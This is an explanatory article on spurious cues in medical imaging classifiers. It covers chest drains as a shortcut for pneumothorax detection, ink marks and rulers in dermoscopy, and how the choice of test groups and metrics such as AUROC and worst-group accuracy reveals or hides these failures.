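# Spurious cues in medical images as tests of group robustness

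## What the images show and what is being tested

A medical image classifier is a program that learns from thousands of labelled images to score a new image for signs of a disease. These classifiers often learn to rely on features that accompany a disease but aren't part of it, such as a tube in the chest, ink on the skin or a metal letter in the corner of an X-ray. Such a feature is a spurious cue if it is associated with the diagnosis in the training images but isn't evidence for it in the setting where doctors will use the model. Researchers have labelled these cues image by image in parts of several public datasets, and they use the labels to check whether a classifier still works on images that contain only the cue or only the disease.

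The standard example comes from *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), which examined a neural network that another researcher had trained on a public collection of chest X-rays. The network was tested on detecting pneumothorax, a lung collapse caused by air between the lung and the chest wall. It scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A radiologist noted which test images showed a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The network scored 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. Four in five of the pneumothorax images had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been diagnosed and treated.

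A hospital would want the software for the remaining fifth of patients. Kale and Bajwa (2026) point out in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* that an untreated pneumothorax can kill within hours, whereas Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judge that a patient with a drain in place is at almost no risk of harm from the condition. They call the general problem hidden stratification, meaning poor performance in a subset of cases that the dataset's labels do not distinguish. It could not have been found from the 0.87 alone.

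### Lungs, drains, skin and side markers

A healthy lung lies against the chest wall. In a pneumothorax, air enters the thin space between them, for instance after an injury or a needle biopsy, and the lung shrinks away from the wall. The typical symptoms are chest pain and shortness of breath, according to the notes to *PTX-498*, a collection of pneumothorax X-rays from Fudan University. On an X-ray, radiologists look for the edge of the shrunken lung, which appears as a fine line with darkness beyond it in place of the lung's normal markings. The affected area is often tiny. In one dataset where radiologists outlined each pneumothorax by hand, Kale and Bajwa found that the median outline covers 0.8% of the image.

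A chest drain is much easier to see. It is a tube that runs from outside the body into the chest, and most kinds show up on an X-ray as a long bright line. Doctors use several kinds, and *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) lists pigtail catheters, pleural tubes and thoracostomy tubes, based on terms from radiologists. The drain and the disease do not always occur together. Doctors also drain fluid from chests that contain no stray air, and they commonly leave a drain in for a while after the lung has expanded again. A small pneumothorax may never need a drain.

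Dermoscopy is magnified photography of skin lesions. The doctor holds a lens against or just above a mole, with lighting that suppresses glare from the skin's surface, so the picture shows colours and pigment patterns that the naked eye would miss. The picture may also show a ruler laid beside the lesion to record its size, or ink marking it for removal. Clinicians tend to measure and mark the lesions that worry them, so rulers and ink can accompany a diagnosis of melanoma.

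A side marker is a small metal letter, L or R, that the radiographer places in the field of the X-ray to label the patient's left or right side. It appears white in the image because metal blocks X-rays. The shape and position of markers vary between hospitals, so a network can use the marker to identify where the image was taken. If one hospital treats sicker patients than another, knowing the hospital helps the network predict the diagnosis. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives such metal tokens as its example of a spurious cue in pneumonia detection.

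Researchers have no settled vocabulary for this problem. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) found work on it under "artifacts", "shortcuts", "bias" and "hidden stratification", and complained that this makes related research hard to find. They also add the patient's position in COVID-19 X-rays to the list of cues.

### Where the diagnoses come from

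Most of the evidence comes from a few public datasets. For the three largest collections of chest X-rays, researchers wrote software to extract diagnoses from the written report hospitals already held for each examination, rather than having doctors label the images.

The oldest of the three is ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with 112,120 frontal X-rays of 30,805 patients. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) first released a version with eight diseases, in *ChestX-ray8*, and later extended it to fourteen findings. One of these, pneumothorax, is labeled in about 5,300 images. Their software picks out disease names in the radiologist's report and discards those the radiologist ruled out or was unsure about. In a phrase like "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", a simple search for negations may recognize only the first disease as ruled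 out and count the other two as present, so the team wrote rules that follow the grammar of the sentence.

CheXpert (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. A program labels them using the "Impression" section of each report, where the radiologist sums up. It marks each of fourteen observations as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report does not mention it. The program checks for phrases that express uncertainty before it looks for negations, because otherwise the word "exclude" would make it label "cannot exclude pneumothorax" as negative. Radiologists labelled the validation and test sets from the images, but those sets contain only 200 and 500 examinations.

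MIMIC-CXR comes from patients of the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with 377,110 images, labelled by running two text tools, CheXpert's and NegBio, over the reports. X-ray machines write text into the picture, and the de-identification software blacked out names and dates but kept what a radiologist might need, such as the orientation of the image. When people checked a sample by hand, one of the most common reasons they asked for a second opinion was text giving a location within the hospital, such as "MICU" for the medical intensive care unit. Intensive care patients are very ill, so this text can be a spurious cue to the condition of their lungs.

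To check labels of this kind, Wang and colleagues had two annotators read 900 reports. For pneumothorax, the annotators agreed with 94% of the software's positive labels, and the software found 99% of the positives they had marked. But this compares two readings of the report without checking either against the X-ray. For *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays*, two emergency physicians later went through NIH images labeled with pneumothorax and had to pick out the ones that really contained it. Reports are also messages between doctors, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suspect that radiologists often leave out findings that do not matter to the case, which the software then cannot recover.

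The labels in the SIIM-ACR Pneumothorax dataset come from the images rather than from report text. It has 12,047 X-rays, 22.2% of them positive, and a radiologist outlined the pneumothorax in each positive image. The Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) and the American College of Radiology made the dataset for a public competition. SIIM describes it as new annotations on the NIH collection, so a model that does well on both datasets has been tested on new labels but on images from essentially the same hospital.

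Skin images usually come from the archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC). Researchers mostly use its competition datasets, which contain tens of thousands of dermoscopy images. The labels rarely come from text mining. A melanoma label is normally based on a pathologist's examination of the removed tissue, while many harmless lesions are labeled using only an expert's opinion or an uneventful follow-up.

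None of these datasets came with a column for the spurious cue. CheXpert's nearest equivalent is the observation "Support Devices", which applies to more than half of its examinations and does not separate chest drains from other tubes or pacemakers.

### Four groups and the scores

Once somebody has recorded the cue, every image has two relevant labels, the diagnosis *y* and the cue *a*. The pair *g* = (*y*, *a*) is the image's group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set up their tests with one group for each combination, and most later work does the same. Two diagnoses and two states of the cue make four groups. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, arrange pneumothorax and drains in a two-by-two grid. They call cases that follow the training correlation aligned and cases that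 break it misaligned. The table does the same for 1,000 imaginary X-rays. The counts are invented, except that 80% of the pneumothoraces have a drain, as in the opening case.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|
| Chest drain | Aligned: under treatment (80 images) | Misaligned: drain for fluid, or the air has already gone (20 images) |
| No chest drain | Misaligned: not yet treated, or too small to need a drain (20 images) | Aligned: the ordinary X-ray without a collapsed lung (880 images) |

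The patients in danger are those in the bottom left cell. The cases in the top right cell are less dramatic, but they do occur. Wang and colleagues print a report from the NIH collection in which a chest drain "remains in place" and the radiologist finds no pneumothorax.

A rule that ignores the lungs and labels an image "pneumothorax" whenever it shows a drain would be right on 960 of the 1,000 images, an accuracy of 96%. Its sensitivity (called recall in some papers), the share of diseased images that it flags, is 80 out of 100. Its specificity, the share of disease-free images that it does not flag, is 880 out of 900, or about 98%.

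The score in the opening case was the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly drawn diseased image gets a higher score than a randomly drawn healthy one, with a tie counting as half. It suits models that produce a graded score, because nobody has to choose a cut-off first. For a yes-or-no rule it equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.89, which is slightly above the real network's 0.87. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the 0.89 depends on the invented 20 in the top right cell. The real network also responded to the lungs to some extent, or it would not have reached 0.77 on patients without drains. Still, a rule that contains no information about lungs can evidently reach a respectable AUROC.

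Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the accuracies measured separately in each of the four groups. The drain rule gets 100% in both aligned groups and 0% in both misaligned ones, so its worst-group accuracy of zero exposes it. All the images in a group share a diagnosis, so accuracy within a group is the sensitivity or specificity for patients with or without the cue. An AUROC needs both diseased and healthy images, so it cannot be computed for a single group, and anyone who reports one "without drains" has to choose which healthy images to include.

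### Why ordinary training uses the cue

Ordinary training, which the technical literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a network's parameters to make its average error on the training images as small as possible. Write *L*<sub>g</sub> for the average error in group *g*, *n*<sub>g</sub> for the number of images in it and *n* for the total. The quantity that training reduces is then

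$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{g} \frac{n_g}{n}\, L_g ,$$

whereas a test on the worst group looks at the largest single *L*<sub>g</sub>. In the table each misaligned group has a weight of 2%. A network can fail on both and lose very little.

The formula does not distinguish signs of disease from features that happen to accompany it. Any feature that lowers the average is useful, and the drain lowers it a great deal, because 80% of the imaginary patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, compared with about 2% of the others. Drains are also easier to detect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that drains are highly recognisable, while small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough that radiologists commonly miss them. A network that has learned to find drains has already removed most of its error, and learning to detect the faint line at the lung's edge would improve its results on comparatively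 few images.

Better networks have the same problem. Kina and Petersen make this point about large pretrained encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers that a small classifier then uses. If the drain can be detected from those numbers and is correlated with the label, nothing in training stops the classifier from using it. Even an ideal statistician with a blurred view of the lung would be right to use the drain, as long as future patients came from the same mixture as the training images. But the mixture can change. In an emergency department where nobody has been treated yet, there are no drains, so a model that counts a missing drain as a sign of health will give everyone a lower score for collapsed lung, including the patients who have one.

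### Pasted backgrounds and clinical routine

Much of the methodology for such tests was developed on Waterbirds, a dataset with an artificial correlation. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training set they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 5% on land, and did the reverse with landbirds. The groups are defined as before, with bird type in place of the diagnosis and background as the cue. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

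The researchers made the pictures, so they know the group of each one without looking. They could also place each type of bird equally often on land and on water in the validation and test sets, which gave them enough rare cases to measure performance with some precision. They note that they could not balance their other datasets this way. With X-rays, the number of pneumothoraces without a drain depends on how many patients were X-rayed before treatment, and somebody has to go through the images to find these cases.

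Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the class. A pasted forest fits that definition because it has nothing to do with the bird in front of it, but a chest drain fits it badly. Doctors insert a drain when they find something wrong in the chest, often the disease the classifier is supposed to detect, so the drain does predict the diagnosis on the wards where the training X-rays came from. Whether it is spurious depends on where the model will be used and what the doctors there already know about the patient.

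## Chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs

The network in the opening case is a DenseNet-121, a common 121-layer image-recognition network. John Zech had trained it on ChestX-ray14 to reproduce CheXNet, a chest X-ray classifier from Stanford that many later studies use as a baseline. Zech's network did about as well on pneumothorax as the original. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used it as a test case for studying, more generally, how to find out that a model fails on a group of patients the dataset doesn't label. They tried three approaches.

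In schema completion, experts list the important subtypes of a disease before seeing the model's output, then label each one in the test images. The team did this for hip fractures from the Royal Adelaide Hospital and found that a network detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones. The method covers only the subtypes that the experts thought to list, and the lists get long. In *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon mention a skin dataset with over 2,000 diagnostic categories that still omitted important visual variants, such as lesions with skin markings. A list of disease types could easily omit chest drains too, because a drain is not a type of pneumothorax.

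Error auditing starts from the model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewed examples of the DenseNet's false alarms and missed cases, and noticed that pneumothoraces without a drain were unusually common among the missed cases. The radiologist labeled the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains only after noticing this. An audit depends on what the auditor can notice, and this auditor knew the dataset well. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, had already reviewed many of its images and found drains in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

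Algorithmic measurement uses a program to look for subgroups. Just before its final score, the network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a standard clustering method called k-means can group images with similar lists. The team ran k-means on the pneumothorax images alone, with two to five clusters, and looked for large clusters with very different error rates. Drains were present in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster. Without using drain labels, the program had largely separated patients who had drains from those who didn't, although a person would still have to look at the clusters to see what distinguished them. The method worked less well on a collection of bone and joint X-rays. A network there had an AUROC of 0.91 for abnormalities in general and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, but degenerative disease made up similar shares of the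 two clusters (12% and 8%), so the clustering would not have revealed the network's weaker performance on it.

### How far to trust the first result

The gap between 0.94 with drains and 0.77 without is easier to picture as the share of cases missed at a fixed cut-off. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the sensitivities at a specificity of 0.50, a very lenient setting at which the network flags half of all patients who have no pneumothorax. At that setting, it missed 15% of the pneumothoraces without a drain and 1% of those with one. It would miss at least as many at any stricter cut-off.

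Their other comparison, a positive predictive value of 0.90 for pneumothoraces with drains and 0.60 for those without, is harder to interpret. Positive predictive value normally means the share of flagged images that really show the disease. But false alarms show no pneumothorax, so they can't be sorted into these two groups unless somebody has also labelled drains on the images without the disease. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* gives the same two figures for the accuracy of the dataset's own labels, 90% for pneumothorax overall and 60% for cases without a drain. The 0.90 and 0.60 may therefore describe the labels rather than the network.

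If so, some of the gap in AUROC could come from bad labels. Suppose that 40% of the drain-free images labeled as pneumothorax don't show one, and that the network scores them like any other image without the disease. Those images would contribute an AUROC of 0.5, and the network would need about 0.95 on the real cases to average 0.77. The assumption about scores is extreme, since an X-ray whose report led the software to record a pneumothorax probably looks more suspicious than average. Still, the 2020 result alone can't separate reliance on drains from label errors.

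The 80% figure is also uncertain. The two scores probably use the same negatives (images without a pneumothorax), namely all of them in the test set. In that case the overall AUROC must equal the average of the two scores, weighted by the share of pneumothoraces that have a drain:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{all}} = w \cdot 0.94 + (1-w)\cdot 0.77 .$$

With *w* = 0.80 this gives 0.91, but the published overall score is 0.87, which corresponds to a share of about 59%. Either the share was lower among the images that the team scored, or the team used a different comparison from the obvious one.

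### Repeating the test on two datasets

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with tighter controls. They trained a DenseNet-121 only on CheXpert images, half of which showed pneumothorax. Training sets ranged from 4,000 to 24,000 images, and they drew three sets of each size. They then built three versions of a 600-image test set, each with 300 images showing neither pneumothorax nor a drain and 300 showing pneumothorax. All the pneumothorax images had drains in the first version, none had them in the second, and half had them in the third. Two data science students had labelled the drains in the CheXpert images.

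When trained on 4,000 images, the network had an AUROC of 0.80 on the pneumothoraces with drains and 0.70 on those without. Training on 24,000 images raised the scores to 0.85 and 0.77, which narrowed the gap only from 0.10 to 0.08.

The team also tested the same networks on ChestX-ray14, a dataset from another hospital that was not used in training. The scores were 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without, about twice the gap on CheXpert. Compared with CheXpert, scores fell by 0.04 for patients with drains and 0.11 for patients without. One explanation is that drains look much the same everywhere, while the faint signs of a small pneumothorax vary more with the equipment and the patients. But ChestX-ray14's labels may be wrong for many cases without drains, which would also lower the score for those cases. The CheXpert result doesn't depend on those labels, though CheXpert's labels also come from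 radiology reports.

### The choice of negative images

None of the negatives in these test sets had a drain. The drain rule from the introduction, which flags every image with a drain, would therefore score 1.0 on the test with drains, where every pneumothorax image has one. It would score 0.5 on the test without drains, because it would give every image the same output. If some of the negatives had drains, both scores would fall by half the share of negatives with drains, and the gap would still be 0.5.

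The gap can be larger if the negatives change along with the positives. Rueckel, Trappmann and colleagues at the university hospital in Munich made this comparison in 2020, in *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*. They collected 6,434 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,652 of them with a pneumothorax, which annotators had examined directly for pneumothorax, its size and any drain. They tested CheXNet and a second network, both trained on public datasets with labels from reports. For a pneumothorax on one side of the chest, CheXNet had an AUROC of 0.765 and the second network 0.704. Neither network could distinguish pneumothoraces without drains from negatives with drains, but CheXNet reached 0.875 in distinguishing large pneumothoraces with drains from negatives without them.

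*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) breaks down CheXNet's results for these patients by the size of the pneumothorax. In the unfavourable comparison, CheXNet scored 0.59 for pneumothoraces less than 1 cm wide, 0.48 for those of 1 to 2 cm and 0.55 for those above 2 cm, so it did no better on large collapses. These scores are close to chance, whereas the drain rule would score 0 here, because it would rank every negative above every pneumothorax. CheXNet therefore evidently picked up some signs of the disease, but the drains in the other images roughly cancelled them out.

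The drain rule would do much better on all the patients together. In the Munich collection, 73% of the one-sided pneumothorax cases had a drain, as did 13% of the negative cases. Flagging every patient with a drain would therefore give a sensitivity of 0.73, a specificity of 0.87 and an AUROC of 0.80. That is higher than the 0.765 of CheXNet, which used the whole image.

People had examined these X-rays, so errors in report labels cannot explain the result. The Munich team also compared each group of pneumothoraces with all the negatives, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues probably did. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021) report that a prototype trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 0.77 on pneumothoraces with drains and 0.60 on those without. The gap of 0.17 is as large as the original one. Averaging the two scores, weighted by the share of drains,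 gives the reported overall AUROC of 0.73, so these figures are consistent with each other.

Rudolph and colleagues also tested CheXNet on 563 X-rays from the emergency unit, taken with the patient upright and with no drains or other foreign material in the picture. This is closer to how a hospital would use the software. CheXNet scored 0.72 for pneumothorax, lower than its score of 0.889 in the original CheXNet paper suggested. The pooled judgements of trainee radiologists scored 0.96, and those of trainee doctors from other specialties scored 0.84. Drains may not account for the whole shortfall, because a network can do worse in a new hospital for many reasons.

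### Differences between men and women

Drains also explain why networks that detect pneumothorax often do better for one sex than for the other, even after training on equal numbers of men and women. Researchers had been studying this difference as a question of fairness, and earlier work had ruled out one anatomical explanation, shadows from breast tissue.

In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a more elaborate form of the clustering described above. They trained a ResNet-50, another standard image network, on ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert, and added a layer that compresses the network's description of each image to 128 numbers while keeping what matters for the diagnosis. They clustered images with and without the disease separately. Because the AUROC can only be calculated on a mix of the two, they ranked the clusters by the Brier score, the average squared difference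 between the predicted probability and the true answer of 0 or 1. The share of images with drains differed between the best and worst clusters. In both datasets and for both sexes, the network also gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with drains, whether or not the patient had a pneumothorax.

In CheXpert, about half of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain, regardless of sex, but among patients without pneumothorax the share was 23.0% for men and 14.7% for women. A network that relies on drains to detect pneumothorax will therefore give more false alarms for men. Predicting pneumothorax from the presence of a drain alone would score about 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found higher scores for women.

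To test the explanation, Olesen and colleagues compared AUROC for men and women on CheXpert twice, once with drains as they occurred and once with drains equally common in both sexes. The difference was clear in the first comparison (p < 0.001) but no longer statistically significant in the second (p > 0.1). This is fairly direct evidence, because only the mix of test patients changed. It does not exclude a smaller contribution from other illnesses, which also differed between the clusters. The team could not run the same test on ChestX-ray14 because its negative images had no drain labels. Among that dataset's pneumothorax images, they counted drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women, far below the 80% in the original study, and they urge caution about the labels because of this discrepancy.

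Olesen and colleagues also found a possible new cue in the clusters for atelectasis, a condition in which part of the lung loses its air and collapses inward. In images from the best and worst clusters, they noticed the wires of electrocardiogram (ECG) monitors, which record the heartbeat. They labelled 100 images from each cluster. Among patients without atelectasis, wires appeared in 95% of the images in the worst cluster and 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, wires appeared in 50% of the images in the worst cluster and 99% in the best. These results are consistent with the network treating wires as a sign of the disease, and wires might also help explain differences between men and women in atelectasis scores. Unlike with the drains, though, the team did not report a test with the wires balanced.

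### Vision-language models

The networks described so far learned from fixed lists of diagnoses, while newer models learn from X-rays paired with the text of their reports. Many follow the design of CLIP, which trains one network for images and another for text so that an image and its matching text produce similar lists of numbers. Such a model can classify images without further training (zero-shot classification). The richer text might lead such a model to rely more on the lungs.

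Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six CLIP-based models on ChestX-ray14. They calculated each image's probability of pneumothorax by comparing how close it lay to the phrases "Chest Pneumothorax" and "Chest No Findings". Five models did better on images with drains. The exception was CXR-CLIP, although in the abstract they report better performance with drains for all the models. This exception is not encouraging, because CXR-CLIP scored 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, slightly worse than guessing.

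The differences ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, but they are not differences in AUROC. Sourget and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, and rescaled it to allow for π, the share of images with the disease:

$$\text{AUPRC}_{\text{adj}} = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{AUPRC})}{\log(\pi)} .$$

On this scale, a random guesser gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. A gap of 0.30 on it can't be compared with the gap of 0.17 that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

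Sourget and colleagues also don't say which negatives went into each group. They define the groups by whether the patients with pneumothorax have drains, which would allow the same negatives in both. But they also labelled drains on the negatives, which may mean they split those by drain too. The manual drain labels from Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, covered only pneumothorax images, so Sourget and colleagues trained a drain detector on those labels and ran it on the other images.

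Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) later examined one of the six models, MedCLIP, more closely. Their paper, *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, kept the model's image network frozen and trained small classifiers on its output using ChestX-ray14. The final classifier had an AUROC for pneumothorax of 0.839 overall, 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for patients without. Judged by this gap of about 0.03 alone, the problem seems to have almost disappeared.

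It probably reflects a different comparison. Pedersen and colleagues list negatives with and without drains separately, and their overall score isn't the 0.830 that a common set of negatives would give. They most likely compared patients with drains only with each other, and did the same for patients without drains. A drain is then no help in either group, because a network could raise its score for every patient with a drain by any fixed amount without changing either AUROC. The table shows how much the design matters, with the drain rule's scores in the last column.

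| Study and test images | Negatives | AUROC with drains | AUROC without drains | Drain rule, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | Probably all, in both tests | 0.94 | 0.77 | Always 0.5 apart |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert | Without drains, in both tests | 0.85 | 0.77 | 1.0 / 0.5 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | Without drains, in both tests | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.0 / 0.5 |
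| Rudolph and colleagues, Munich | Opposite drain status to the positives | 0.80–0.88 | 0.48–0.59 | 1.0 / 0 |
| Pedersen and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 | Probably the same drain status as the positives | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.5 / 0.5 |

The first three rows are roughly comparable. The Munich figures exaggerate the gap relative to them, and the MedCLIP figures can't show reliance on drains even if it is strong. The MedCLIP figures also depend on the automatic drain labels, which mark a drain in 46% of the negatives, compared with 13% in Munich. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five of the negatives themselves and found that three had drains the detector had missed.

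Pedersen and colleagues mainly wanted to know where in the network the cue appears. An image network processes a picture in stages, from simple textures to larger shapes. They attached a small classifier, called a linear probe, to each of the 16 building blocks of MedCLIP's image network and another to the end. For each probe, they measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5. Boland and colleagues had earlier done this with artificial cues and found that noise spread over the whole picture affected the early layers, while a small red square affected the later ones. A drain is more like the square, so Pedersen and colleagues expected it to appear in the later layers.

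Confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks, and then the groups separated. It rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for patients with pneumothorax and stayed below 0.25 for those without. Among patients without pneumothorax, it was somewhat higher for those with a drain. Pedersen and colleagues see this pattern as a sign of a localised cue, but the evidence is weak. The main split is between patients with and without the disease, which any working classifier would produce. Confidence was also measured as distance from 0.5 in either direction, so the higher values for negatives with drains could mean that the network leaned towards pneumothorax or that it was more confident of its absence.

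They also ran the probes on PadChest, a Spanish collection, and split the patients by the make of X-ray machine. For pneumothorax, confidence jumped as early as the third block, which would fit a cue such as the noise pattern of a particular machine. But only 4 of the 82 pneumothoraces in that test set came from one of the two makes. Images from that make also have a letter "R" in the corner, so the probes could not show which feature the network was using.

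## Ink marks and rulers in photographs of skin lesions

Ink marks and rulers usually appear in a skin photograph before a pathologist has settled the diagnosis, whereas a chest drain appears in an X-ray after a doctor has found something wrong. The ink and rulers are therefore signs of a doctor's suspicion. That suspicion is often right, and a network that uses these cues is partly relying on the judgement it is supposed to support.

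The strength of the association between ink and diagnosis depends on which lesions a study includes. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* compares melanomas that have grown into the deeper skin with those still confined to the surface layer, and some of its images show surgical marks. Every lesion needed removal, so ink was probably less of a problem there than in a mixture of melanomas and harmless moles, though doctors might still have outlined the thicker melanomas more often.

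### The same moles with and without ink

The most direct test of ink comes from Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*. They prepared three versions of the images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas): one without ink, one with violet surgical ink next to the lesion, and one cropped to leave the ink out. Some of the marks were real ink on skin, and the team added others digitally. They ran all three versions through a commercial classifier trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopy images.

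| Version of the picture | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | Specificity | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 17 | 84.1% | 22 | 0.97 |
| With ink | 58 | 45.8% | 23 | 0.92 |
| Cropped | 3 | 97.2% | 23 | 0.99 |

Ink marks raised the melanoma scores, and the classifier flagged more than three times as many harmless moles. The lesions were the same with and without ink, so harder cases can't explain the increase. The drain studies could not rule out that explanation, because their images with and without a drain showed different patients' lungs.

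The AUROC hardly reflects the problem, because the ink raised the scores of moles and melanomas together. But a clinic that uses a fixed cut-off would notice the change at once, since the classifier would recommend removing about half of the harmless moles marked with ink. The experiment provides much less evidence about missed melanomas. Only one melanoma's classification changed when ink was added, and 23 cases are too few to measure a small loss of sensitivity.

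The cropped pictures also produced fewer false alarms than the pictures that never had ink, 3 against 17. Something else around the moles may have raised the scores of the ink-free pictures, or the classifier may do better when the lesion fills the frame.

Other researchers could not investigate this further because the classifier and images are proprietary. In *Skin Deep Unlearning*, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2021) studied the same two cues in the public ISIC images. They labelled the images for ink and rulers, and duplicated melanoma images with marks in the training set to strengthen the correlation between marks and melanoma.

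### Where the ruler story comes from

The ruler is the more famous example, but the original evidence for it is much weaker. It comes from *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018), a three-page response to two letters about skin cancer software. While arguing that training images need to vary in angle, lighting and background, Narla and colleagues remark that their algorithm seemed more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, and that lesions photographed with rulers were more often malignant in their dataset. The passage gives no figures for how common rulers were or how much a ruler changed the score.

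The Stanford dermatologist Roberto Novoa, one of the authors, described the same problem in an interview with The Daily Beast and said that the dermatologists had tended to measure only lesions that worried them. The interview links his remark to the classifier in *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017), which was trained on about 129,000 images and did as well as a group of dermatologists on biopsy-tested cases.

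A later retelling, quoted by Alex (2023) in *AI and the ruler*, claims that an analysis of the network's attention revealed the ruler as the most influential thing it looked for. The 2018 passage mentions no such analysis. It reports a tendency and gives a plausible explanation for it, but does not show that the network was mainly a ruler detector.

Later studies deliberately looked for such effects. *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) cites one in which a network responded to reflections, gel and rulers as well as to medically relevant features. Another found that models trained on biased data made more mistakes on images with black frames or ruler marks.

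### Predicting melanoma with the lesion hidden

In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) removed the lesions from images and tested whether a network could still recognise melanoma from what was left. They used 2,594 images from the ISIC archive and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection for dermatologists.

They hid the lesion in three steps, and trained and tested a new network at each one. First they blacked out the lesion but left its silhouette, so the network could still use the shape of the border. Next they covered the silhouette with a black rectangle, which left only the lesion's approximate size. Finally they enlarged every small rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels to hide the size as well. The images were 299 by 299 pixels, so a centred box of that size covers 70% of the picture.

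In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) repeated all these experiments with the background erased. They replaced each pixel outside the lesion with that pixel's average over the training images, so every picture had the same surroundings. The table gives the AUROC for both studies. The networks in the two Atlas columns were trained only on ISIC images.

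| What the network could see of the lesion | ISIC | ISIC, background erased | Atlas | Atlas, background erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.835 | 0.771 |
| Silhouette only | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.723 | 0.690 |
| Black rectangle around it | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Black box over most of the picture | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.641 |

The network still scored 0.71 with most of the picture covered. The 2019 study compares this with a benchmark of 0.67 from 157 German dermatologists, who judged 100 ISIC images on screen. The comparison is loose because the dermatologists saw different images with a different mix of diagnoses. But 0.71 is far above chance, and the result held up on the Atlas, so the network had not merely memorised quirks of one collection.

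Not all of the above-chance performance comes from spurious cues. The scores in the last row of the background-erased columns should be 0.5, since those pictures show neither the lesion nor its surroundings, but they are 0.60 and 0.64. The box probably reveals some information about the lesion's size and position, because it grows when a lesion is too large for 250 pixels and sits off-centre when the lesion does. Size is a legitimate sign, because melanomas tend to be larger than harmless moles.

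The increase from 0.60 to 0.71 on the ISIC images is better evidence that the background matters, though some of the information in it may be medical. Bissoto and colleagues point out that the skin around a lesion can provide real context for the diagnosis, and dermatologists check it for sun damage and other moles. The experiment shows that networks can use the surroundings, but it doesn't show what information they take from them.

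The 2019 study also tried adding information, giving the network maps of features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma, such as pigment networks and globules. Performance did not improve, even when the network received the maps along with the complete image.

### Seven artefacts and their correlations

To find cues in the background, Bissoto and colleagues checked all 3,466 images by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, the edges of the gel that doctors put under the lens, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and coloured patches. They trained a separate network to detect each one. The networks detected every artefact well, even with 90% of the pixels covered, but did less well when transferred from ISIC to the Atlas.

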